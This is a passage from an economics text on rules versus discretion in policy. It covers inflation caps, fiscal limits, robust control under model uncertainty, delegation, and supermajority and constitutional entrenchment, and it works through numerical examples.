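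Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, give New Zealand's 1989 central bank law as a real example. It required the bank to keep prices stable but let the Treasury override this requirement. They also discuss the gold standard, which governments suspended during wars. Everybody can see that a war has broken out, so a wartime suspension need not make people doubt a government's promise to restore convertibility later.

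### When to adopt a rule, and when to leave it

Haubrich and Ritter also ask when a government should adopt a rule if it can still adopt one later. In their example, the government sees each year's shock and then decides whether to commit itself to zero inflation forever. The rule is better than discretion on average, and in any single year it is better if the shock is smaller than about 1.22 in either direction. But a government that waits can commit next year, so it should commit now only if the shock is smaller than 1.02. If the variance of shocks rises by 10 percent, this second limit falls to 0.96.

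This is Bernanke's bad news principle applied to a commitment, but the delay is usually short. The government waits in about 30 percent of years, so the chance that it will still be waiting after five years is about 1 in 400. This example assumes that shocks are independent from year to year, and the wait could be longer if bad spells tended to last.

In a second version, the government can leave the rule, but both adopting and leaving it carry a cost. For a middle range of shocks, a government with a rule should keep it and a government without one should not adopt it, so the best policy depends on what the government did before as well as on the current state of the economy. Raising the cost of leaving hardly affects when the government should adopt the rule, because it seldom expects to leave. Raising the cost of adoption has a much larger effect. This suggests that a planner who worries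 that a strong commitment will put people off making it should raise the cost of leaving and keep the cost of adoption low.

### The inflation cap

A clause for exceptional events does not settle how much freedom the bank should have in ordinary years. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, answer this for a bank that shares society's aims but knows something the public does not. In their main example, unemployment is n + πᵉ − π, where n is its natural rate, and society's loss is proportional to

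(n + πᵉ − π)² + (π − θ)²

Here θ is the inflation rate that would do the least harm this year. It averages zero, and only the bank observes it. Once wages are set, the bank wants inflation of (n + πᵉ + θ)/2. Without a constraint, it would produce average inflation of n, although the best average is zero.

Athey and colleagues show that society should either cap inflation and leave the central bank free below the cap, or fix the inflation rate. In the table, θ is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.

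| Natural unemployment n | Best cap | Share of states in which the bank is free | Average inflation with the cap | Average inflation with full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 83% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 63% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 38% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

The bank should have no discretion when n is at least the distance from zero to the lowest possible θ, which is 1 here. Suppose inflation is fixed at zero and people expect zero. A bank with the lowest θ has the strongest reason to want prices to fall, but if n is 1 or more, even this bank would not choose inflation below zero, and every other bank would choose more. Discretion would then only allow more inflation, and people would expect it.

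Athey and colleagues prove that society gains nothing by punishing a bank for high inflation this year with a tighter cap next year, provided the distribution of θ meets a standard condition. A bad policy next year would hurt society as much as it hurts the bank, so the threat does more harm than good. The cap therefore need not depend on what the bank did in the past. Since θ in one year is unrelated to θ in the next, society would choose the same cap every year. It can safely leave the cap open to revision, as long as it decides before people set wages.

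Athey and colleagues point out that many people think central banks in advanced countries have little special knowledge but should have a great deal of discretion. The result makes these views hard to reconcile, because in their model a bank with no private information should have no discretion, apart from a clause for rare events. They ask why monetary policy should differ from environmental policy, where legislatures leave regulators only limited discretion.

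### Promises about next year

Output in that model depends on what people expected inflation to be this year, whereas in the New Keynesian models that many central banks use, it depends on what they expect inflation to be next year. McCallum urged economists to make this change, and Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2017), in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, show that a constant cap is no longer the best policy after it.

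Suppose output exceeds its best level by this year's inflation minus the inflation people expect next year. An unusual shock makes inflation of 2 the least harmful rate this year. That will push output 2 points too high if people expect zero inflation next year, but only 1 point too high if the bank can credibly promise inflation of 1. When next year comes, the promise will already have had its benefit, and the bank will want to let inflation fall back to zero. The promise therefore needs a lower limit on inflation, which a cap doesn't provide.

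Waki and colleagues find that society should set both an upper and a lower limit each year, based on what the bank promised the year before. If the promise is close to what the bank would do anyway, the bank can have full discretion. The band narrows as the promise moves further from that, and an extreme promise leaves no discretion. This can happen only at the start; the bank always keeps some freedom afterwards, because an extreme promise would make the next year's band too harmful.

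If the limits had to be the same every year, society should set them so wide that they never bind. This finding depends on the kind of temptation in the model. In the quadratic example, the bank has no standing wish for higher output and is tempted only to abandon past promises. A fixed limit is a poor remedy for that temptation because the promises change.

Clayton and Schaab (2025), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, extend the theory to private information that persists. Central banks do change their targets. New Zealand's began as 0 to 2 percent and became 0 to 3 percent in 1996 and 1 to 3 percent in 2002. In the model, the bank may revise its own target, but only for the following period. It pays a penalty of

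b × (inflation − target)

having set both the target and b, the strictness of the penalty, one period earlier. This achieves the same result as a perfect commitment in a world where everyone can see what the bank knows. The reason is that the bank and the government disagree only about the present. Both want the best policy from next period on, so the bank can be trusted to choose next period's target but not to change the current one.

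The right length for this notice period depends on how far ahead firms look. In one standard model, Clayton and Schaab find that almost all useful promises concern the next five years, which supports reviewing the target every five years, as the Bank of Canada does. They also find that a lasting fall in the natural rate of interest calls for a higher and more flexible target, while a weaker link between output and inflation calls for a lower and stricter one.

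Clayton and Schaab's result is stronger than those of Athey and colleagues or Waki and colleagues, partly because the penalties hurt only the central bank. A hostile parliamentary hearing might be such a penalty. Clayton and Schaab say it is unclear how much of the result would hold if punishing the bank also hurt society.

### Budgets when needs persist

Halac and Yared's work on fiscal rules starts from that harder case, in which punishing a government also hurts the country. A short numerical example shows why, in their 2014 model, the threat of lax limits later can still deter overspending now.

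Suppose that limits that are too lax next year would do harm of 10 if needs are low then and 2 if they are high. If needs have an 80 percent chance of staying the same, a government whose needs are low today expects harm of 8.4 from lax limits, and one whose needs are high expects 3.6. If high and low needs were equally likely next year whatever they are today, both governments would expect harm of 6, and the threat would achieve nothing.

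The rule that is best when chosen at the outset therefore sets limits that depend on the whole history of spending needs. Halac and Yared find that each year of high needs weakens later discipline and that a year of low needs restores it. During a run of high-need years, the limits alternate between looser and tighter, because a government that already faces a loose limit has less reason to exaggerate its needs. In the long run, this rule can drive the country to the maximum possible debt, even where a rule reset every year would lead it to accumulate assets.

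This commitment is hardest to keep when it requires too little discipline, because a government free to reset the rule would cancel the lax limits. If each government can reset the rule before it learns its own needs, the best rule it can set is a debt limit based on current debt and last year's needs. The assumption that governments can reset the rule is probably more realistic, since, as Halac and Yared note, they can often renegotiate fiscal rules for the following year.

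### Limits that a government can break

All of this assumes that a government cannot ignore its limit. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022), the government can borrow whatever it likes, and society can only penalise it afterwards. The penalties, which might be sanctions or higher interest rates on the country's debt, have a maximum size and hurt society too. A breach can also set a precedent, as in Chile, where one government broke a fiscal rule in 2009 and the next continued to ignore it.

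Halac and Yared find that society should impose either no penalty or the largest one available. A moderate penalty still harms society whenever it is imposed, but it deters fewer governments than the largest one would. If the distribution of needs meets a certain condition, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach.

If that penalty is too weak to enforce society's ideal limit, society can either loosen the limit until every government obeys it or keep a tighter one that governments with the greatest needs will break. The tighter limit is better only if penalties are weak and very high needs are relatively unlikely.

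To illustrate this with Holmström's example, let the government's bias be 0.3 and its need θ lie between 0 and 1 with density 2(1 − θ), so that high needs are rare. A penalty adds the same amount to the planner's loss and the government's.

| Maximum penalty | Best limit | Need above which the government breaks it | How often it does | Tightest limit that every government would obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
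| 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4% | 1.0 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 0.81 | 0.4 | – | never | 0.4 |

Stronger penalties lead to a tighter limit and fewer breaches. So a country that strengthens enforcement, for example by creating an independent fiscal council, should tighten its limit too. If all needs were equally likely, society should never set a limit that any government would break, and with a maximum penalty of 0.09 the best limit would be 1.0. Halac and Yared find more generally that when high needs become more likely, the limit should be looser and breaches should happen in a narrower range of circumstances.

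Breaches therefore don't show by themselves that a fiscal rule is badly designed. A rule that governments occasionally break, with severe consequences, works much like one with an escape clause. A fiscal rule also doesn't necessarily need an outside enforcer. In the 2019 version of the paper, Halac and Yared show that if successive governments have to enforce the rule themselves, the punishment for a breach is a temporary spell of overspending. Like the wage setters' loss of trust in Barro and Gordon's model, this punishment works only if today's decision-maker cares enough about what happens later.

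### Paying for proof

A penalty applies to any government that exceeds the limit, whether or not its need is real. An audit can check whether the need is real, so *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* favours a limit with an escape clause when audits are cheap.

In Holmström's example with equally likely needs and a bias of 0.3, the best cap without audits is 0.7, and the planner's expected loss is 0.054. If an audit costs her 0.04, the best rule of this kind sets the limit at 0.2 and gives the agent exactly what he needs when an audit shows that he needs at least 0.4. Audits then take place 60 percent of the time, and her loss falls to 0.029. The limit is much tighter than the cap because it no longer has to allow for large needs. If an audit cost more than 0.09, which is her loss from letting the agent choose freely, the cap without audits would be better.

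Trade agreements similarly combine a cap with an escape. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how members of the World Trade Organization must prove that circumstances justify a tariff before setting it above their binding, the maximum they agreed to.

When audits are more expensive, the planner may prefer to require an audit only for intermediate actions and permit lower and higher ones without one. But Halac and Yared find that if she cannot commit to an inefficient outcome after an audit, a limit with an escape clause is best whatever audits cost.

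## The case for simple rules when the model may be wrong

To choose the best inflation cap or savings floor, a planner has to know how strong the temptation is, how often each level of need occurs and what her policy will do. Often she does not know which description of the world is right. Economists call this model uncertainty, to distinguish it from not knowing which outcome a known model will produce. Some see it as a reason to adopt a simple rule and keep to it.

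Milton Friedman argued for a simple rule in monetary policy because he thought policymakers' information and tools were so imperfect that well-meant attempts to steady the economy could destabilise it (Buol and Vaughan, *Rules vs. Discretion*, 2003). A change in monetary policy affects spending only after a delay, and nobody knows exactly how long the delay or how large the effect will be. In 1960 Friedman proposed holding the growth of the money supply to between 3 and 5 percent a year, though he thought having a constraint mattered more than the exact figure.

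Bad timing alone can make a well-meant policy harmful. Suppose output would have a variance of 1 if the central bank did nothing, and the bank's actions cause fluctuations that also have a variance of 1. The total variance is 2 + 2r, where r is the correlation between the two. With perfect timing, r is −1 and output is steady. But the bank reduces the variance only if r is below −0.5. At −0.3, its actions tend to push output in the right direction but still raise the variance to 1.4. If it acted only 30 percent as strongly, the variance would fall to 0.91. A bank with poor timing should therefore do less, and it should do nothing only if it has no idea of the timing.

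Fischer's objection still applies, because a bank that knows its limits could choose to do less without a binding rule. A bank that knows little loses little by binding itself, because the rule keeps it from using only a little information. But the benefit of binding must come from something other than the bank's ignorance.

### How much to do when the effect is uncertain

In 1967 William Brainard worked out how strongly to act when the effect of a policy is uncertain. Let T be the gap that a policymaker wants to close. A dose x of policy closes kx of it, where k has mean m and variance s². The expected squared miss is

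E(T − kx)² = (T − mx)² + s²x²

The first term is the average miss, squared. The second is the uncertainty that the policy itself adds, which grows with the square of the dose. The sum is smallest at

x = mT/(m² + s²)

With m = T = 1 and s = 0.5, the best dose is 0.8, although a policymaker who was sure that k was 1 would choose 1. Uncertainty about the size of the gap does not lower the best dose if it is unrelated to k, because it adds the same amount to the loss at every dose. The policymaker should therefore act on the best estimate of the gap.

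One case that fits these numbers is a k of either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability.

| Dose | Loss if k = 0.5 | Loss if k = 1.5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.67 (best if k = 1.5) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 (Brainard) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 (best if k = 0.5) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Central bankers often cite this principle. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". But Brainard's own paper contained exceptions. A larger dose is better if the policy tends to be strongest when the gap is largest. If c is the covariance between the policy's strength and the gap, the best dose is (mT + c)/(m² + s²), so a covariance of 0.3 raises it from 0.8 to 1.04.

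*A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver 2020) shows that caution can also backfire when people foresee it. Suppose inflation equals what people expect, minus a shock of 1 that everybody saw coming, plus kx, and the bank wants inflation of zero. If people expect zero, the bank chooses a dose of 0.8 and inflation averages −0.2. But people who understand the bank will expect inflation below zero, which widens the gap the bank has to close and makes it do more. Expectations settle at −0.25, so the bank faces a gap of 1.25 and chooses a dose of 1, which its caution was meant to avoid. Inflation is still too low on average, and the bank's expected loss is 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a bank bound to ignore its own uncertainty.

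This answers Fischer's objection, because a bank that judges its own ignorance correctly still gains by binding itself. Dupraz and colleagues call the problem a cautiousness bias. Unlike the inflation bias, it can arise in a bank that cares only about inflation. They suggest appointing a banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, a remedy similar to Rogoff's conservative banker. But this banker will respond too strongly to shocks that nobody foresaw, for which 0.8 was the right response.

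### Planning for the worst case

Brainard's policymaker can at least put probabilities on k. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from engineering, called robust control, for policymakers who cannot. The policymaker starts from a model that she thinks is roughly right and imagines an opponent who distorts it, within some bound, so as to do her the most harm. She then chooses the policy whose loss is smallest under the worst distortion. For a model M, a policy K and a distortion Δ, she solves

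min over K of [max over Δ of L(K, M + Δ)]

The opponent is only a device for finding a policy's weak points, and a wider bound represents less trust in the model.

In the table, the worst-case loss is smallest at a dose of 1, so a policymaker who plans for the worst chooses a larger dose than Brainard's policymaker. If k could be anything from −0.5 to 2.5, she would not know the direction of the policy's effect, and her best dose would be zero.

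Most studies of monetary policy that use this method recommend stronger responses than a central bank would choose if it were certain of its model. Dupraz and colleagues list work by Giannoni, by Onatski and Stock, and by Söderström and Leitemo. In Giannoni's explanation, the bank follows the natural interest rate, the one that would keep the economy steady, more closely because it fears what will happen to output and inflation if its own rate drifts away from it.

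Uncertainty about how long inflation lasts has a similar effect. Suppose inflation is one point too high, and a fraction ρ of that excess will carry over to next year, minus the amount x that the bank removes. The bank's loss is (ρ − x)² + x², where the second term is the loss from the policy action itself. This is smallest when x = ρ/2. A bank that believes ρ is 0.75 therefore removes 0.375, while one that knows only that ρ is between 0.5 and 1 prepares for the worst case, ρ = 1, and removes 0.5.

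Söderström found in 2002 that uncertainty about persistence can call for stronger action even from a bank that assigns probabilities to it instead of planning for the worst. An uncertain ρ multiplies the inflation the bank leaves behind, so leaving less reduces the uncertainty about next year, whereas an uncertain k multiplies the bank's action, so weaker action reduces the uncertainty. Barlevy has argued that the stronger responses come less from the worst-case method than from the problems to which economists have applied it.

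A planner who knows that her model may be wrong therefore has to know which part is in doubt before she can conclude that policy should be cautious. If she plans for the worst, she may also find her rule hard to keep, as Lim and Park's drug regulator does.

### Testing rules in several models

Another approach is to test the same rule in several models. In 1993 John Taylor suggested that the Federal Reserve set its interest rate at 2 percent plus inflation, plus half the excess of inflation over 2 percent, plus half the percentage by which output exceeds its potential. If inflation is 4 percent and output is 1 percent above potential, the rate should be 7.5 percent. A first-difference rule also responds to inflation and output, but it sets the change in the rate rather than its level, so the rate keeps rising as long as inflation is too high and output is at its potential.

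In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998) compared such rules in four models of the US economy, some with more than 100 equations. The models differed on basic facts. For example, inflation was highly persistent in two of them, while in a third its correlation with its own past disappeared after about four quarters. For each model, they found the rules that kept inflation and output steadiest for a given amount of movement in interest rates, then tested those rules in the other three models.

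First-difference rules did much better than Taylor-type rules in all four models. A first-difference rule designed for one model also came very close to the best attainable result in each of the others. More complicated rules, which respond to more variables or to earlier values of output and inflation, usually brought very small gains in the model they were designed for and often did poorly in the others. The dose of 2 in the table is an extreme case of this problem. It is perfect if k is 0.5, but if k is 1.5 it does four times as much damage as doing nothing.

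Later work gives this conclusion mixed support. *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy* (Taylor and Williams, 2010) concludes that simple rules are often more robust than fully optimal ones. *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models* (Levin, Onatski and colleagues, 2005) finds that simply stabilising wage inflation does almost as well as the optimal policy, even when the bank is unsure of the model's parameters. But the optimal policy depends heavily on the model's assumptions about wage setting.

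A first-difference rule looked robust in all four models in the 1998 comparison, but all four assumed that people forecast rationally. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland, in *Evaluating Rules in the Fed's Report and Measuring Discretion*, added models in which people look only at the past, and in those models the rule makes the volatility of output and inflation infinite. When people look ahead, a small rise in the interest rate has a large effect because they expect more rises to follow. Without those expectations, the bank has to keep raising the rate until inflation returns to target. By then the rate is far too high, and each correction can overshoot by more than the last.

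The best coefficients for a simple rule can also depend on the model. Cochrane and colleagues describe a test of 100 versions of a Taylor-type rule in two well-known models. The best version had coefficients of 1.0 on inflation and 0.3 on output in one model, and 0.1 on inflation and 1.0 on output in the other.

They also find a loophole in the Federal Reserve's published version of the first-difference rule. The rule starts from last period's actual interest rate, so any departure from the rule becomes the starting point for the next decision. They compare this to a diet that allows as many donuts as the dieter ate yesterday. Their alternative starts from the rate the rule prescribed last period.

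History seems to favour rules, although the evidence is hard to interpret. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan compared periods when the Federal Reserve kept close to a rule with periods when it did not, measuring losses by squared deviations of inflation and output. Average losses when the Fed strayed from the rule were 3.17 times as high for Taylor's original rule, 1.85 times for a version that responded more to output, and 1.70 times for a version estimated from data. In a later test of 400 rules, nearly all gave a ratio above one. But bad times may cause departures from a rule as well as result from them. The results may also be similar across so many rules because the same bad years count as departures from most of them, especially the 1970s, when interest rates were far below what Taylor's rule prescribed.

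### Protection against bad governments

So far we have assumed that the policymaker is competent and well-meaning. Stokey thinks that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from interest groups, and that rules can protect people from both.

In a numerical example of her model with alternating governments, households receive 3 units of goods each year, which they can invest at a return of 20 percent or hide from the tax collector. The government needs 2 units in half of all years and nothing in the others. It can tax invested goods or wages. Taxing goods already invested does not discourage work, so a short-sighted government raises all its revenue that way. The tax rate on invested goods is then 67 percent in years of high spending and 33 percent on average, which is more than the 20 percent return.

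A farsighted government wants people to keep investing. If such governments were always in office, they would tax capital at about 51 percent in years of high spending and subsidise it at 11 percent in other years. The average would be 20 percent, just low enough to make investment worthwhile. But people do not know whether the next government will be farsighted or short-sighted. A farsighted government therefore has to offer investors better terms to make up for that risk, and it funds these with higher taxes on wages.

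Society could instead cap the tax on capital at 40 percent. Both types of government would then charge 40 percent in years of high spending and nothing in other years, so the average would again be 20 percent. A farsighted government would lose only the ability to vary the tax on capital to keep the wage tax steady. The cap is better if the chance that the government is short-sighted exceeds 40 percent.

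That threshold is probably too high for most real cases. Stokey compares the cap with discretion at its best, when farsighted governments behave well because people would otherwise stop investing. Investments in her model also last only one year, and she points out that a bad government could do much more damage to factories that last for decades.

### Delegating without knowing the odds

The best cap on a better-informed agent depends on how likely each state is. Two papers from 2026 analyze what a planner should do when she doesn't know these probabilities.

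Jia assumes that the planner knows only the average of the agent's favourite action. Suppose his favourite is always between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, and the planner's is always 0.25 lower. If she leaves him free, she loses 0.0625 in every state. No fixed cap can guarantee her a smaller average loss. If his favourite is always 0.5, a cap of 0.75 has no effect, so she still loses 0.0625. A cap of 0.25 would be ideal in that case, but she would lose 0.156 on average if his favourite were 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

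She can do better by drawing the cap at random and announcing it before the agent chooses. The best lottery sets the cap at 0.75 half the time, at 0.25 about 7 percent of the time, and between those values the rest of the time. A distribution that is especially bad for one cap is less bad for others, so the lottery reduces the worst-case loss.

| | Worst-case loss | Loss if all states are equally likely |
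|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Fixed cap of 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| Best random cap | 0.0540 | 0.0504 |

Although the lottery gives a better guarantee, the planner does worse with it than with a fixed cap of 0.5 if all states are in fact equally likely. She also has to bind herself to the result of the draw, because if it produces a cap of 0.75, her worst-case loss is 0.0625 again and she would like to redraw. Jia notes that legal caps set by lottery are rare, although banks have extended credit limits at random in experiments.

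The planner in *Delegation without Priors* doesn't know even the average. She knows only that her own favourite action is between 0 and 1 and that the agent's is higher by b. If b is 0.5 and she must choose a fixed set of permitted actions, the best she can guarantee is a loss of at most 0.25, either by leaving him free or by fixing the action at 0.5. A lottery can keep her expected loss to at most 0.1875. With probability one third, she fixes the action at 0.25, and otherwise she lets him choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The first option protects her when the right action is low, and the second when it is high.

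The best rule always permits a default action,

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

and sometimes also permits a range of higher actions, with limits drawn at random. Her worst-case loss is then a₀². For a b of 0.5, the default is 0.408 and the loss is about 0.166. She never permits anything between 0.408 and 0.592. An agent in the lowest state wants 0.5, so he would take any action in that gap in preference to the default. Companies often budget in a similar way, with a routine level of investment and a much larger amount for projects that clear a hurdle. The same rule is still best if the planner knows only that the bias is somewhere between zero and b.

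The elaborate rule is hardly worth having when the bias is small. If b is 0.1, its guarantee is only about a hundredth of one percent better than that of full discretion. In the delegation models, the planner's ignorance favours discretion, because the agent knows the state and she has no good basis for choosing which actions to forbid. Ignorance favoured a rule for Friedman because the central bank itself doesn't know what its actions will do, so binding it wastes little information.

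### Committing now or learning the model first

In the earlier example, the policy's effect k is either 0.5 or 1.5. A policymaker who knew k could hit the target every year, which would reduce the expected loss from 0.2 a year under a fixed dose of 0.8 to zero. Until the policymaker learns k, the fixed dose is still better than doing nothing, which results in a loss of 1 a year. Using the policy is also the only way to learn k.

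Now suppose the planner must either fix the dose at 0.8 permanently or leave it to a bank that will eventually learn k but wants to close a gap of 1.3 instead of 1. Until the bank learns k, it chooses a dose of 1.04, and the planner's expected loss is 0.272 a year, which is 0.072 more than under the fixed dose. Once the bank knows k, it always overshoots by 0.3, and her loss is 0.09 a year, which is 0.11 less than under the fixed dose. Over ten years, she should leave the dose to the bank only if it will learn k within about six years. If the bank would overshoot by more than 0.45, she should fix the dose even if it already knows k.

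Learning may take longer than that. Tetlow (2010), in *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States*, studied 46 successive versions of the main model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting and found important differences in their key properties. Repeated re-estimation can even make matters worse, as it did in Kydland and Prescott's simulations. A robust rule has a related weakness, since it protects only against the models its designer thought to include.

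The planner would do better still with a provisional rule. She could fix the dose at 0.8 now and replace it once she knows k herself, which would reduce her loss to zero from then on. But if only the bank learns k, it can claim that k is 0.5 whenever it wants a larger dose. Likewise, a central bank free to choose between the two models with opposite coefficients could defend either policy. A provisional rule also has to be easy to replace, so a short-sighted government could replace it too.

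## The case for rules that are hard to change: constitutions and supermajorities

One answer to this problem is to let later governments replace a rule only if more people agree than an ordinary decision requires. Lawyers call this entrenchment. A constitution that parliament can amend by simple majority leaves almost as much discretion as an ordinary law, while one that nobody can amend commits later governments fully. Most constitutions fall in between, and many require two thirds of the votes for an amendment.

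The two-state example shows how requiring more votes can help. Suppose B is the standing rule, and a committee of five decides whether to depart from it and take A. When A is right, each member has a 90 percent chance of seeing this. When A is wrong, each has a one-third chance of giving in to temptation and voting for it. The members' errors are independent.

| Votes needed for A | A passes when right | A passes when wrong | Expected value |
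|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 21% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 92% | 5% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.4% | 0.79 |
| A forbidden | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Requiring four votes works best. It stops most of the mistaken departures and few of the justified ones, whereas under unanimity a single member who fails to see that A is needed can block A. Ernesto Dal Bó made a similar argument in *Committees with Supermajority Voting Yield Commitment with Flexibility* (2006).

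The extra votes help only because members are tempted independently. If all five were always tempted at once, A would pass a third of the time when it was wrong, however many votes it needed. A delay works better against a brief temptation that everyone shares. Sweden's parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. If the temptations at the two votes were independent, the chance of a mistaken change would fall from one third to one ninth, although justified changes would also be delayed.

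### The best majority

Suppose a person must choose a voting rule before she knows which side of future votes she will be on. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, argue that she should add up two costs. One is the harm she expects from decisions that go against her, which falls as the required majority rises and is zero under unanimity, when she can veto anything. The other is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises slowly at first because a group that needs only some of its members can turn to someone else if one of them demands too much. It rises steeply near unanimity, because every member becomes indispensable and can hold out for most of the gain.

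Let k be the share of votes required. Suppose the expected harm is 100(1 − k) and the cost of agreement is 4k/(1 − k).

| Share required | Harm from being outvoted | Cost of agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Two thirds | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| Four fifths | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 36 | 46 |

The total is smallest where a small increase in k reduces the harm by exactly as much as it adds to the cost of agreement. Here that means 100 = 4/(1 − k)², so k is 0.8. If the harm is h(1 − k) and the cost of agreement is ck/(1 − k), the best share is

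k = 1 − √(c/h)

A simple majority is best only if h is four times c. If h were 400 instead of 100, the best share would be nine tenths. Buchanan and Tullock also find nothing special about 51 percent. They expect people to want larger majorities for decisions that could do them more harm, above all decisions about property rights. Their example is a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot.

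The voting rule also affects which activities people will entrust to government. If leaving an activity to private choice would cost this person 45, she will want the government to take it over only if the required share of votes is between about 61 and 90 percent. Below that range she has too much to fear from the decisions, and above it the bargaining costs too much.

Buchanan and Tullock count bargains that never happen as part of the cost of agreement, so their second curve includes the flexibility that a demanding rule gives up. The argument also requires people to be unsure of their future position. Buchanan and Tullock concede that it has little relevance to a society split into fixed groups, one of which already holds more power. Members of that group know they will usually win, so they have no selfish reason to protect the losers.

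### When the founders cannot list future reforms

People who write a constitution cannot foresee every future reform, so they cannot list which ones to adopt. They can only settle how later generations will decide. *Incomplete Social Contracts* (Aghion and Bolton, 2003) examines which voting rule people would choose if they did not know whether they would gain or lose from future reforms. It finds that some form of majority voting is better than unanimity whenever compensating the losers is costly.

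Suppose useful reforms give 60 percent of people 3 each and cost everyone else 2 each, for an average gain of 1 per person. Harmful reforms give 60 percent of people 1 each and cost everyone else 3 each, for an average loss of 0.6. Supporters can win over opponents by compensating them in full, but delivering 1 in compensation costs supporters 1.5, because taxes and administration waste the rest.

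| Votes required | Useful reform | Harmful reform | Average if equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Three quarters | 0.85 | 0 (blocked) | 0.43 |
| Unanimity | 0.60 | 0 (blocked) | 0.30 |

Under the three-quarters rule, supporters have to win over another 15 percent of the population. For a useful reform this costs 0.45 per head of population, well below their gain of 1.8. For a harmful one it costs 0.675, more than their gain of 0.6, so they drop it. Unanimity also blocks the harmful reform, but it makes supporters of the useful one spend more on compensation. If delivering compensation of 1 cost them more than 2.25, they would drop the useful reform too.

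If losers could be compensated at no cost, unanimity would be ideal, since every useful reform would pass and no harmful one could. If more than 80 percent of proposals were useful, a simple majority would be better than a three-quarters rule. The right degree of entrenchment therefore depends on what kinds of reform the founders expect, which is what they know least about.

### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

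Once people know their own positions, they may no longer agree on the voting rule they chose. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) calls a rule self-stable if no alternative could defeat it in a vote under that rule.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose that in a group of five, three members each support any given change with a probability of two thirds, the fourth with a probability of one half and the fifth with a probability of one third. A member gains 1 from a change she supports and loses 1 from a change she opposes. She prefers requiring two votes to requiring three if there is a more than 50 percent chance that she supports a change that has exactly two supporters. That chance is 51 percent for each of the three members most open to change, so under a three-vote rule they can lower the requirement to two. But the other two members prefer the three-vote rule,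 and their two votes are then enough to restore it. Requirements of one, four or five votes also lose to some alternative.

A group can avoid this by using one rule for ordinary business and a stricter one for changing that rule. If changing the voting rule takes four votes, the three-vote rule stays in place, because only three members want to lower it. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has at least one self-stable two-rule constitution. A group can construct one by adopting some member's favorite rule for ordinary business and requiring unanimity to change it, since that member will never agree to a change.

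This construction also suggests that a rule's stability is weak evidence of its quality. In the example, a four-vote requirement for changing the rule would protect a two-vote rule just as well as a three-vote rule. Yet the only additional changes a two-vote rule allows are those that two people support and three oppose. Barbera and Jackson argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure, but a constitution can endure simply because too few people dislike it to change it.

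### Binding people who are not yet born

In the arguments so far, the people who chose the rule also had to live under it. In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that one generation has no right to bind the next. From French mortality tables he calculated that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He expected the objection that later generations could repeal what they disliked. He answered that repeal is not equivalent to expiry, because no government is so well designed that a majority can always get its way without obstruction.

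Madison replied in February 1790 that a government which came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age gives to institutions, and that each expiry would invite factional conflict or leave the country with no government at all. Property would lose value as the date approached, because owners could not know which laws would protect it afterwards. The inventor who doubts that the government will honour her patent has the same worry. Madison also pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens. If one generation borrows to repel an invader, for example, it is fair that later generations, who enjoy the country's independence, help repay the debt. He argued that people who live under a law and do not repeal it have tacitly consented to it. Without tacit consent, he thought, even majority rule would have no basis, because each newcomer would have to agree to it expressly.

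Jefferson and Madison disagree about whether laws should expire or continue by default. The default determines whether a law's supporters have to assemble a majority to keep it or its opponents have to assemble one to end it. A supermajority requirement makes the default matter more, because it lets a minority keep a law that most people would not pass today.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended Madison in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), arguing that constitutional rules, like the rules of grammar or chess, make an activity possible as well as limiting it. A parliament that had to decide every year how to hold elections would have little time for anything else, and whoever held power could choose the procedure that kept them there. Early generations can therefore leave later ones freer by settling such questions for them. The argument works best for rules about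 procedure. It gives less support to a constitutional limit on public borrowing, because a parliament can function well without such a limit.

Jon Elster did much to popularise the idea that a society can bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. But in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he came to doubt that the comparison fits constitutions. He quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics try to bind only others. Framers may want to restrain their political opponents or protect their own privileges. Elster also noted that Ulysses had sailors and ropes, whereas nothing outside a society can hold it to its constitution.

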